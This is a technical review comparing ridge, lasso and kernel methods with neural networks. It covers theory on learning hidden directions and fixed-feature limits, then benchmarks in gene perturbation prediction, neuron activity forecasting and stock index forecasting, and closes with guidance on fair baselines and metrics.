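Networks can find a few important weighted sums of the predictors, called directions, that nobody specified in advance. Ridge can also fit curves, but only with features chosen before training. When there are many predictors, ridge can need an enormous number of observations to learn a simple curve along one unknown direction. The lasso needs far fewer if the target has a sparse formula in a list of features short enough to search.

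### Ridge with nonlinear features

Ridge predictions are linear in the coefficients, but the features can be any fixed functions of the predictors. For example, a straight line cannot fit y = |x|, but ridge can approximate it with a curve if we add x² as a second predictor. The objective stays convex because x² is another column of X.

Writing out all the features soon becomes expensive. With p = 1,000 predictors, there are 501,501 features if we include a constant, the predictors, their squares and all pairwise products. A kernel avoids the list. The n-by-n system for ridge uses only the inner products between observations, so all we need is a function K(x, x′) that computes the inner product of two feature lists directly. For the features above (some of them multiplied by √2), it is

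K(x, x′) = (1 + xᵀx′)²

which takes about 1,000 multiplications instead of half a million. Kernel ridge regression puts these values for all pairs of observations in a table K, solves

(K + λI)a = y

and predicts f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

Suppose there are three observations of y = |x|, at x = −1, 0 and 1. As λ → 0, the solution is a = (½, −1, ½), and the prediction is

½(1 − x)² − 1 + ½(1 + x)² = x²

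This curve fits all three observations, although at x = ½ it predicts ¼ instead of ½.

### Random hidden units

Fitting only the second layer of a two-layer ReLU network is ridge regression. The random features method fixes the first-layer weights at random values. If these weights are standard normal, the average product of a hidden unit's outputs for two inputs x and x′ is a kernel K(x, x′). Its formula is the earlier one for two units in the teacher–student networks, with x and x′ replacing the two weight vectors. An infinitely wide network with a frozen first layer is therefore kernel ridge regression with this kernel. According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014), approximating such a kernel to within an error ε typically takes on the order of 1/ε² random units, or about 10,000 for an error of 0.01.

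The linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel is also ridge regression on fixed features. Montanari shows that its excess risk hardly depends on the width m once the number of first-layer weights, m times p, is well above the sample size n. Adding more units beyond that point does no harm, but it doesn't help the method learn more complicated functions.

### How many observations fixed features need

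In high dimensions, fixed features learn polynomials one degree at a time. Montanari presents a theorem, proved with Ghorbani, Mei and Misiakiewicz, for predictors spread evenly over a sphere and kernels that depend only on xᵀx′. If n is well above pᵏ but well below pᵏ⁺¹, kernel ridge learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k or less, and almost nothing of the rest. No other method based on such a kernel does better. The theorem covers the kernels of fully connected networks with many layers.

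These are the numbers for p = 1,000:

| Degree k | Terms of that degree | pᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500,500 | 1 million |
| 3 | 167 million | 1 billion |

The limit arises because a kernel of this type has no preferred direction and so gives every cubic term the same weight. As the double descent example showed, ridge on M uncorrelated features of equal variance leaves about 1 − n/M of the signal unexplained. With 10 million observations and 167 million cubic terms, ridge would learn about 6% of the cubic part. Learning most of it takes on the order of a billion observations.

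An arbitrary cubic polynomial has 167 million unknown coefficients, so a network could not learn it from a small noisy sample either. But the theorem applies to each target separately, so kernel ridge needs just as many observations for a cubic that depends on a single direction. A network can learn such a cubic from far fewer observations.

### Targets that depend on one direction

Suppose the outcome is g(vᵀx) plus noise, where v is an unknown vector of length 1. If we know g, only the p entries of v are unknown. Let g be a steep S-shaped curve, close to a step from −1 to 1. When vᵀx is roughly normal, the linear part of g accounts for 64% of the variance of g(vᵀx), the quadratic part for none and the cubic part for 11%. With p = 1,000 and 10 million observations, kernel ridge can learn the linear and quadratic parts but not the cubic part, so it leaves about 36% of this variance unexplained.

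A network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = g(wᵀx), can learn the same target from far fewer observations. Montanari describes a result by Bai, Mei and himself that requires the following:

- The network uses the same g as the target.
- The function g is strictly increasing and smooth, with bounded derivatives.
- The number of observations is at least a constant times p log p.

Gradient descent with very small steps then converges exponentially fast to the best w, and the excess risk is at most a constant times p log n / n. For p = 1,000 and n = 1 million, p log n / n is 0.014.

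The training objective is not convex, but its gradient always points the right way. Without noise, the slope of the squared error in the direction from v to w is the average of

(g(wᵀx) − g(vᵀx)) · g′(wᵀx) · (wᵀx − vᵀx)

Because g is increasing, the first and last factors have the same sign and the middle one is positive. The slope is therefore positive, so a small step against the gradient brings w closer to v.

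This argument fails for functions that go up and down, such as g(z) = z³ − 3z. If the cosine of the angle between w and v is ρ, the correlation between the unit's output and the target is ρ³. A random starting direction typically has a ρ of about 1/√p, or 0.03 for p = 1,000. The correlation is then 0.00003, and its slope with respect to ρ is only 0.003. Gradient descent may need many more than p log p observations to detect that slope despite the sampling noise. Parity is a more extreme case.

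Extra width can also remove the network's advantage. Montanari considers a network with m hidden units for the same kind of target, where the output is divided by √m and m is at least on the order of n²/p. For p = 1,000 and n = 1 million, that is about a billion units. Gradient descent reaches zero training error, but the first-layer weights barely move, so the network predicts about as badly as kernel ridge. The single unit predicts much better, even though it generally cannot fit noisy data perfectly, because training moves w towards v. The wide network can fit the data without this change.

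The size of the advantage depends on g. If the target is a single ReLU unit, its linear part explains 73% of the variance, and the linear and quadratic parts together explain 97%. Kernel ridge therefore leaves little of the variance unexplained once n is well above p².

### A lasso penalty on infinitely many units

A convex method can also find hidden directions if it uses a lasso penalty to choose among all possible hidden units. As explained earlier, weight decay on a sufficiently wide ReLU network has the same effect as this penalty. Bach compares the lasso penalty with a ridge penalty on the same infinite set of units.

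Let the second-layer weights of m units be c₁/m, …, cₘ/m. The lasso penalty is the average of |cₖ|, and the ridge penalty is the average of cₖ². Using a single unit with a weight of 1 means setting its c to m and all the others to zero. The lasso penalty is then 1 for any m, while the ridge penalty is m²/m = m. As m grows, ridge therefore has to spread the weight over many units, most of which point in the wrong direction when p is large.

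Bach bounds the excess risk of the network with the lasso penalty for targets with limited slope. The table omits constants, and its last column also omits the logarithms.

| Target | Bound on excess risk | Increase in n needed to halve the bound, for p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | √p / n^(1/2) | 4 times |
| Sum of k ReLU units | k√p / n^(1/2) | 4 times |
| Any function of one direction | √p · log n / n^(1/4) | 16 times |
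| Any function of three directions | √p · log n / n^(1/6) | 64 times |
| Any function of all p predictors | log n / n^(1/(p+3)) | 10³⁰² times |

The network doesn't need to know the directions, or how many there are. With the ridge penalty, Bach obtains a good rate for linear targets but only the last row's rate for the others. The theorem about polynomial degrees shows that ridge does badly for predictors on a sphere, which an upper bound can't prove. Bach also shows that some functions that depend on one direction and have about p/2 derivatives have an infinite ridge penalty, while two bounded derivatives are enough for a finite lasso penalty.

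If the first-layer weights also have an absolute-value penalty and the directions are sparse, the bounds depend on the number of predictors, p, mainly through log p. The network can then select variables for a nonlinear function even when p is much larger than n, without strong assumptions about correlations. For a sparse linear target, its excess risk falls as √(log p / n), the same rate as in the lasso bound that does not require a restricted eigenvalue condition.

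These guarantees assume that we can solve the convex problem. The algorithm described earlier adds one unit at a time, each time looking for the w of length 1 that maximises

|r₁·max(0, wᵀx₁) + … + rₙ·max(0, wᵀxₙ)|

where r₁ to rₙ are the current residuals. For squared error, the objective after t steps exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to 1/t. But each step is NP-hard, and so is coming within a constant factor of the best unit.

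When units output only 0 or 1 and the residuals are +1 or −1 in equal numbers, the best unit is the one whose flat boundary best separates the positive residuals from the negative ones. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved that, even when some boundary classifies 99% of the observations correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that classifies 51% correctly. Bach notes that the hardness carries over to ReLU units.

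Bach tried replacing the hard step with convex approximations that can be solved in polynomial time, but the resulting guarantee requires a number of observations that grows exponentially with p. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, prove that suitable deeper networks recover the right features as n grows, even with more weights than observations. They study targets built from functions that each have only a few inputs, such as g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)). However, both p and the number of hidden units must be much smaller than n, and the result applies to estimators that maximise the likelihood. Parity is also a composition of two-input functions, so this result does not guarantee that gradient descent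 will find the solution.

### Diagonal and quadratic networks compared with ridge

Finding the best unit to add is easy for some networks. When units square their input, an eigendecomposition finds that unit, according to a result by Livni and colleagues that Bach cites. Defilippis and colleagues analysed such a quadratic network and the diagonal network, which is equivalent to the lasso. They assumed independent standard normal predictors and noisy outcomes from a teacher network of the same type.

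The quadratic network has at least p hidden units, and its second-layer weights are fixed at 1. Apart from scaling and a constant, it predicts

f(x) = (w₁ᵀx)² + … + (wₘᵀx)² = xᵀSx

where S = w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₘwₘᵀ is a p-by-p matrix. The sum of squared weights equals the sum of the eigenvalues of S, none of which is negative. Weight decay therefore acts as a lasso penalty on the eigenvalues and favours a small number of directions. The prediction and the penalty are both linear in S, so training is a convex problem in S. This network can find hidden directions that ridge misses, and the difference comes from the penalty, since both problems are convex.

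In the diagonal teacher, the i-th largest coefficient has a typical size proportional to i^(−γ), with γ > ½. In the quadratic teacher, the eigenvalues fall in the same way. Let N be n for the diagonal network and n/p for the quadratic one. With the best λ, the excess risk of both networks is proportional to

N^(−1 + 1/(2γ)) for N up to about p^(2γ), and p/N beyond that,

apart from logarithmic factors for the diagonal network. No method can achieve a faster rate. Ridge on the same features (the predictors themselves or their pairwise products) learns very little until N reaches about p, and then its excess risk falls as p/N. The table shows these rates for γ = 1 and p = 1,000, without constants.

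| n, diagonal network | n, quadratic network | Ridge | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ridge is therefore suboptimal until N reaches p^(2γ), which is a million here. Beyond that, the data are sufficient to estimate even the smallest coefficients, and finding the large ones first no longer improves the rate. In the second row, ridge has ten times the excess risk of the network. For the quadratic network with N = 100 and a noise variance of 1, the study's formula implies that about 20 directions stand out from the noise.

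Ridge does worse because its single penalty doesn't account for which coefficients are large. In the diagonal case, if we knew the typical size of each coefficient, ridge with a separate penalty for each would be Bayes-optimal. The lasso achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without this information.

A badly chosen penalty can reverse the comparison. Near the interpolation peak, ridge's excess risk grows as λ^(−1/2) when λ shrinks, while the quadratic network's grows faster, as λ^(−2/3), the rate given earlier for the lasso. The network rates describe the global minimum of the training objective, not what gradient descent finds in a limited time. Like the lasso rates, they were derived partly by heuristic arguments, whereas the ridge rates are proved.

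### When the lasso closes the gap

The lasso can match a network's advantage if someone can list the right features in advance. Suppose the target is a sum of five products of three predictors each, chosen from 1,000 predictors. There are 168 million products of up to three predictors, but the logarithm of that number is only 19. By the rule of thumb 2s log p, with s = 5 and the number of products in place of p, about 190 observations might be enough. The products are neither normal nor independent, so the number needed could be considerably higher, but it should be far below the billion observations that a kernel with no preferred direction needs. With 300 observations, one cycle of coordinate descent takes about 10¹¹ multiplications, or ten seconds on a machine that does 10¹⁰ a second.

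This list does not help if the target is (vᵀx)³ and v gives similar weight to all 1,000 predictors. Every product of three predictors then has a nonzero coefficient, so the target is not sparse in this list. It would be sparse in a list of functions of many different directions, but it would take about 10⁶⁴ random directions before one came within 60 degrees of v. The logarithm of 10⁶⁴ is only 147, so the lasso might not need many observations, but no computer could store the features.

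If v involves only two of the 1,000 predictors, a list is practical again, because trying 100 directions for each of the 499,500 pairs gives about 50 million features. Zeger and Pilanci use terms from signal processing, calling such a list a dictionary and each hidden unit one of its atoms. The lasso chooses atoms from a fixed dictionary, while a network can adjust its atoms during training.

### When fixed features are enough

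Ridge on fixed features works well with few predictors. A cubic polynomial in five predictors has only 56 coefficients, including the constant. Ridge can also work with 1,000 predictors if they vary mainly along ten directions and the target depends on those ten, since a cubic in ten variables has 286 coefficients. The theorem about polynomial degrees does not apply in that case, because it assumes the predictors vary equally in all directions. If the target depends on directions in which the predictors hardly vary, ridge loses this advantage.

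Fixed features are also enough when the target is close to linear, or when it is close to quadratic and n is well above p². Learning features offers little benefit if the target depends about equally on very many directions, because there is no small set of directions for a network to find.

With fewer observations than predictors, even a target that depends on only one direction v can be impossible for any method to learn. As in linear regression, the data contain no information about any part of v that is perpendicular to all n observations. A network can then learn the target only if v has further structure, such as sparsity, and the network's penalty or training method favours that structure.

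## Where do linear baselines match deep learning on real data, and where do they lose?

Simple baselines have matched or beaten deep networks at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, but deep networks clearly beat ridge at forecasting the activity of neurons. Some of the successful baselines predict an average or add two measured effects instead of fitting a penalised regression, so their success is not evidence for ridge or lasso. In a comparison of over 600 models of genetic and chemical changes, the information in the features mattered more than the complexity of the method fitted to them.

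### Predicting the effect of changing two genes

In a gene perturbation experiment, biologists raise or lower the activity of one or more genes in a cell and measure how active the other genes become. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs. That is too many to test, so researchers want to predict the results. Several groups have built foundation models of cells, large networks pretrained on measurements from millions of cells and then adapted to tasks such as this one.

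*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares seven deep models with simple baselines. Five are foundation models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two are GEARS, which uses existing knowledge of gene functions, and CPA, which combines the effects of known perturbations.

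The first test used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line, and measured the activity of 19,264 genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and measured error as the distance between predicted and observed activity over the 1,000 most active genes.

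Their additive baseline predicts

activity with A and B changed = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − normal activity

If a gene's activity is normally 5, rises to 6 when A changes and rises to 5.5 when B changes, adding the two increases gives a prediction of 6.5 when both change. This formula has no coefficients to fit and uses no data from pairs, but all seven deep models had substantially larger errors. The result was the same for other sets of genes and when performance was measured by correlation.

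The additive baseline predicts well here because most effects add up. Of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, only 5,035 (4%) differed significantly from the additive prediction. These exceptions, called genetic interactions, are what biologists most want to find. The additive baseline cannot predict any of them, so a deep model could have larger errors overall and still be useful for finding them.

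Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore checked whether the predictions that differed most from the additive ones were real interactions. None of the deep models beat a "no change" baseline, which predicts normal activity for every pair. This baseline does surprisingly well because it always predicts a combined effect smaller than the sum, and most interactions whose type was clear were of this kind (2.3% of all combinations, compared with 0.6% that had an effect larger than the sum). The deep models rarely predicted effects larger than the sum, and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction whichever genes were perturbed.

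### A ridge model for unseen genes

The additive baseline needs measurements of each gene on its own. For a gene that no one has perturbed, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model instead. Let Y be a table of activities with one row per measured gene and one column per training perturbation. The model is

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + average

where G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P describes each perturbed gene by ten numbers, and "average" is each gene's mean activity over the training perturbations. G comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training data vary most, and P consists of the rows of G for the perturbed genes. Only the 10-by-10 matrix W remains to be fitted:

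W = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹Gᵀ(Y − average)P(PᵀP + λI)⁻¹

This is a form of ridge. It exactly minimises a convex objective, the squared error plus the penalties λ‖GW‖² + λ‖WPᵀ‖² + λ²‖W‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for numerical stability and did not tune it, so ridge may perform better with a tuned λ.

| Baseline | Prediction | Coefficients | Penalty |
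|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Normal activity | None | None |
| Mean | Average over training perturbations | None | None |
| Additive | Sum of two measured effects | None | None |
| Linear model | GWPᵀ + average | 100 | Ridge, not tuned |

On three datasets, no deep model consistently beat either the linear model or the mean. This test left out CPA, which cannot handle unseen genes, and scFoundation, which needed genes that the data lacked. So ridge itself only tied with the deep models on unseen genes, and it was the additive formula that clearly won the first test.

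Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave the linear model features from the deep models. With gene features from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model predicted better than the mean, but not consistently better than the version whose features came only from the training data. With features from GEARS or scGPT, it did at least as well as those models did with their own prediction layers.

One version of the linear model consistently beat everything else. It took its description of each perturbed gene from perturbation experiments on a different cell line. Pretraining on perturbations therefore helped, while pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random features. Because the deep models did not have the second cell line's perturbation data, this result shows the value of that data, not an advantage of linear models.

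The benchmark is also limited to four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and mostly uses the deep models' default settings. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues capped fine-tuning at three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes over the data. They asked the developers of each model to review the code for mistakes.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) had similar results with the mean. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, they trained GEARS and scGPT ten times each on three datasets. The correlation between predicted and actual changes from control cells was 0.07 higher for the mean than for GEARS, and 0.10 higher than for scGPT. On the 20 genes that responded most, the correlation was 0.04 higher for scGPT than for the mean, but this difference was not statistically significant.

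Wong and colleagues also found that a widely used copy of one dataset labelled some perturbed cells as controls. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used that copy for one of their three tests on unseen genes. The error affects every method in that test, but not necessarily equally.

### Why predicting the mean can score well

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, explain why the mean is hard to beat. Perturbed cells often differ from control cells in the same way, whichever gene was changed. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the G1 phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. A method that predicts only this shared change can score well without distinguishing one gene's effect from another's.

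Suppose the change in each gene's activity is the sum of a part shared across perturbations and an uncorrelated part specific to each perturbation, and the shared part makes up three quarters of the variance. Predicting only the shared part then gives a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with the true changes.

Viñas Torné and colleagues tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. For single-gene perturbations, predicting the mean gave the highest correlation on all ten. The scores mostly reflected how similar the perturbations in a dataset were to each other. Across datasets, this similarity had a correlation of 0.91 with scGPT's score and 0.95 with GEARS's.

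They then measured changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from control cells, which removes the effect that perturbations share. All methods scored poorly on unseen single-gene perturbations, with scGPT slightly ahead. Its predictions also contained some useful information about groups of genes. scGPT ranked a perturbation that causes high chromosomal instability above one that causes little 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other method did substantially better than guessing on this ranking.

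This metric has drawbacks too. It ignores effect size and depends on which perturbations are averaged. It also makes the mean useless as a baseline, because the mean now predicts a change of about zero for every gene. A fair baseline for scGPT would be a ridge model that makes a different prediction for each perturbation, but the comparison did not include one.

*Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) summarises a different objection from Miller and colleagues, who argue that a good metric should clearly separate a predictor known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Miller and colleagues recommend a squared error that gives more weight to genes that respond to the perturbation, and conclude that deep models do beat uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics.

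A small example shows why the weights matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by 1, the rest do not change, and measurement noise has a variance of 0.09. The expected total squared error is 110 for predicting no change and 90 for a perfect prediction, a difference of only 18%. For the 20 genes that change, the errors are 21.8 and 1.8. But scoring only those genes does not penalize a model for wrongly predicting changes in the other 980, which is why Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze warn that such a selection lacks negative examples. Beating an uninformative baseline is also easier than beating a tuned ridge model.

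*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, grades each perturbation's difficulty by how much of the achievable improvement a simple baseline already captures. Across nine datasets and six kinds of prediction task, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and failed on about 30%. Where they failed, the deep models scGPT, GEARS and PRESAGE were better than the baselines at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response.

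An overall average can hide such gains. If a deep model had 20% less error than a baseline on the hardest 30% of cases and 5% more on the rest, its average advantage would be only 2.5%, assuming the baseline's errors are equally large in both groups. The division by difficulty also favours the deep models to some extent. If two methods are equally good but make different mistakes, each will look better on the cases where the other failed. Scoring the baselines on the cases where the deep models fail would show how large this effect is.

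Baselines lose mostly on perturbations whose effects differ from the dataset's average, but deep models don't necessarily do well on all of these. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) studies models that combine a pretrained encoder with a network that predicts responses, and finds them reliable when the true response is close to one in the training data. A response far from the average can still meet this condition if it is close to that of a related gene in the training data. In the tests by Viñas Torné and colleagues, for example, scGPT was especially accurate for genes involved in making proteins, and many of these genes have similar effects when perturbed.

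### More data and better features

The strongest evidence for foundation models comes from *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (2026), in which Cole, Huizing and colleagues tested more than 600 models. The researchers are all current or former employees of GenBio AI, which develops foundation models, and the comparison includes several of the company's own.

Cole and colleagues also found no clear benefit from foundation models on the dataset from the two-gene experiment, which has 105 usable single perturbations. They then used a larger collection, Essential, with over 2,000 perturbed genes in each of four cell lines. They described each gene by features from a pretrained model and predicted its effect by averaging the effects of the training genes with the most similar features. This method, k-nearest-neighbour regression, fits no coefficients. The trends were similar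 with the lasso.

Some features were now much better than others, and the best came from a network model of protein interactions. In the leukaemia cell line, these features closed 77% of the gap between the error from predicting the mean and an estimate of the lowest error that the experimental noise allows. The ten best sets of features all came from existing biological knowledge, not from models trained on gene activity. GEARS and three kinds of generative model are much more complicated than the nearest-neighbour method, but they did not beat it when it used the best features.

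Features from scGPT also did better than PCA. This does not necessarily contradict Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, because their linear model took its PCA features from perturbation data, while Cole and colleagues computed PCA from unperturbed cells. The main comparison by Cole and colleagues also leaves out the strongest linear baseline from the earlier benchmark, which used perturbations of another cell line. The newer study therefore shows that foundation models can provide useful features, but not that these are better than features from perturbation experiments.

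Cole and colleagues got their lowest errors from a transformer that combines all the sets of features. It reached the estimated noise limit in two cell lines and closed 86% and 53% of the gap in the other two. The limit is somewhat generous because it is the 90th percentile of the errors from resampling the cells. The simple method used only one set of features, and the transformer also trained on several cell lines together. Fitting a ridge or lasso to all the features would show how much of the gain requires a deep network.

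For drugs, no features convincingly beat the uninformative baselines at predicting the size of the changes. On the larger of two drug datasets, some features did help with the simpler task of predicting only whether each gene's activity rises, falls or stays the same.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model, usually with a ridge or lasso penalty, that uses the outputs of a frozen network as features. COALA, described earlier, uses a small ReLU network instead.

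Cole and colleagues ran a test of this kind with GenePT features, which are the numbers a language model produces when given a written description of each gene. These features predicted the effects of perturbations significantly better than PCA on unperturbed cells did, and the pattern was similar with the lasso. A penalised linear model can thus extract useful biology from a language model's representation of text. Part of the advantage comes from the input, because the descriptions summarise earlier experiments that the PCA features do not reflect.

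Probes can also fail because the features lack the necessary information. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to the outputs of Geneformer, scBERT and UCE, which have no built-in way to predict gene activity after a perturbation. These combinations did worse than the additive formula. Either the features or the linear fit could be responsible, and fitting a nonlinear model to the same features would help tell which.

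*A deep dive into single-cell RNA sequencing foundation models*, by Boiarsky and colleagues, fits the same kind of linear model to the original data to identify a cell's type from its gene activity. According to *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026), which reviews this work, logistic regression with a lasso penalty was competitive with scBERT and scGPT. Unlike the results for the mean and the additive formula, this is a success for penalised regression.

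Other studies of the same task disagree. In *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) describe one in which scGPT beat a support vector machine, a classifier that is also convex to train. In another, with labels from physically sorted cells, the support vector machine came first and scBERT second. They also note that the comparison with logistic regression used training and test cells from the same distribution. Pretraining might help more when the test cells come from a different source. For perturbation prediction, they say the question is still open.

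### Forecasting the activity of neurons

Deep networks have a large lead over linear baselines in *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The task is to predict how many times each recorded neuron in a mouse's brain will fire in the next 50 milliseconds, given the activity of all of them over the previous 500 milliseconds. The main comparison uses 39 recording sessions with 27,212 neurons. The first 70% of each session is for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing.

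Minnick and colleagues trained seven networks with about 1 to 2 million weights each, including a transformer and a spiking network, which imitates the pulses of real neurons. Their main score is the correlation between predicted and actual counts for each neuron, averaged with more weight on neurons whose activity varies more. These are some of the results on the validation data:

| Method | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
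|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous count | −0.003 | 0.260 |
| Each neuron's training average | 0.000 | 0.350 |
| Regression on the neuron's own history | 0.001 | 0.253 |
| Ridge on all neurons, λ = 0.0001 | −0.015 | – |
| Ridge on all neurons, tuned λ | 0.023 | 0.813 |
| Spiking network | 0.430 | 0.301 |
| Transformer | 0.492 | 0.286 |
| Mamba (best network) | 0.500 | 0.283 |

Ridge predicts each neuron from about 7,000 variables, ten time intervals for each of roughly 700 neurons. With λ = 0.0001 it fitted the training data perfectly but had no predictive value, as expected from a nearly unpenalised fit with p > n. Tuning λ for each session raised the correlation to 0.023, still about a twentieth of the networks' scores.

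Ridge could probably do better than this. The largest λ that Minnick and colleagues tried was 10,000, and it scored best in 32 of the 39 sessions, so the best value may be larger. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions, so the score need not fall to zero as λ grows. It approaches the score of a predictor with weights proportional to Xᵀy. However, they chose λ on the same validation data they used for scoring, which slightly favours ridge.

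Ridge may also have performed worse because it had too little training data. Minnick and colleagues attribute the perfect fit to having many more features than observations. But the recordings last about two hours, or 144,000 intervals of 50 milliseconds, and a linear model with 7,000 predictors could not normally fit that many noisy counts exactly. The fit must therefore have used only a small part of a recording. Each ridge model also trained on only one session, while each network trained on all 39.

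The size of the lead also depends on the metric. With every neuron weighted equally, the average correlation is 0.027 for ridge and between 0.082 and 0.167 for the networks, so the networks are three to six times better instead of about twenty. The ranking changes under mean absolute error, where repeating the previous count beats the best network because most counts, and therefore most of these predictions, are zero.

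Ridge's absolute error is high because Minnick and colleagues passed its predictions through log(1 + eᶻ), which keeps them positive but turns a correct prediction of 0.1 into 0.74. A Poisson regression with a ridge penalty would avoid this problem because it models counts directly, and it is still convex.

These flaws make the exact gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The networks' advantage was consistent across architectures, and retraining the top three with different random seeds changed their scores by less than 0.001. The comparison cannot separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of learning across sessions.

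### Forecasting the stock market

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from nine predictors, including today's level, interest rates and unemployment. The models were trained on about 3,840 days up to September 2021 and tested on the following 966. The problem is not high-dimensional, but it shows how easily a comparison of linear and deep models can mislead.

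| Method | Typical error, in index points |
|---|---|
| Repeat today's level | 53.16 |
| Lasso | 54.63 |
| Least squares | 54.83 |
| Ridge | 55.08 |

Even with penalties chosen by cross-validation, every regression was less accurate than repeating today's level. With so few predictors, a penalty can remove little variance. Estimating nine coefficients from 3,840 days would have added only about 0.2% to the squared error if the test data had resembled the training data, but least squares had a squared error 6% higher than repeating today's level did.

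A likely reason is that the index rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000 during the test period, so the models had to extrapolate. Shrinkage makes this worse because it pulls forecasts towards the average level in the training data. Ridge would be better suited to predicting the daily change. A very large λ would then forecast today's level plus the average daily change, which is close to the forecast that won. In Shen and Xiu's economic datasets, where the financial outcomes were returns rather than price levels, ridge beat its benchmarks.

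Sitaula and Opitz also identify three practices that make deep networks look better than they are at this task:

- Some researchers smooth the prices in the test data, which can lower the error by 10 to 20 points because a smooth series is easier to predict.
- Some leave out the forecast that repeats today's level, so readers cannot tell whether an error of 55 points is good.
- Some train a network many times and report only the best run. If the errors of 30 runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will be about 2 points below the average by luck alone.

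Together, these practices can lower the reported error from about 55 points to about 34. An error of about 55 is statistically indistinguishable from that of a forecast that repeats today's level. Correlation would not reveal the problem, since it was at least 0.997 for every method in the table.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

A fair test needs a properly tuned penalty. If the best λ is at the edge of the grid, the researcher should extend the grid until the best value falls inside it. The data used to choose λ should be separate from the data used for the final score, and the network's settings should be tuned with the same care. Tuning ridge takes little compute. In the neuron data, all the neurons in a session have the same X, so one eigendecomposition can be reused for every neuron and every λ.

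Both methods should have the same information. When a network has pretrained features, the most informative design fits both a penalised regression and a network to both the raw data and the pretrained features. Suppose the errors are:

| | Raw data | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 10 | 6 |
| Network | 9 | 5.8 |

The network on pretrained features has 42% lower error than ridge on raw data. The full table shows that most of this reduction comes from the features, which ridge can use almost as well as the network.

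The split between training and test data must match the intended use. A model meant to predict the effects of changing new genes should be tested on genes that do not appear in training, not just on new cells with the same genes changed. A forecasting model should be tested on a period after the training period. Testing on randomly chosen 50-millisecond intervals would leak test data into training, because neighbouring intervals are similar.

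Every comparison should also include a trivial predictor that suits the task, such as the mean, the sum of known effects or the latest value. If tuned ridge cannot beat this predictor, beating ridge proves little. Further controls can show whether a pretrained model's features contain real information. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* replaces the features with random numbers in one control and shuffles them in another, using a decision rule fixed before the test. If the random features do equally well, the improvement comes from having more coefficients to fit, not from pretraining.

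The metric should score a repeat of the experiment clearly better than the trivial predictor. If it cannot separate these two, it cannot rank methods that perform between them. No single number was enough in the cases above, so it is best to report at least one measure of error size and one of how well a method distinguishes between cases, with separate results for easy and hard cases. Results for networks should be averaged over several training runs.

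Finally, researchers should report how much computation they used, including for tuning and failed attempts. Each network in the neuron benchmark took one to three hours on a GPU. Solving a ridge system with 7,000 predictors takes about 3×10¹¹ operations, or half a minute on a machine that does 10¹⁰ a second. The networks' lead in accuracy justified the extra hours. Cole and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours for each of two generative methods, and neither beat nearest-neighbour regression on the same features.
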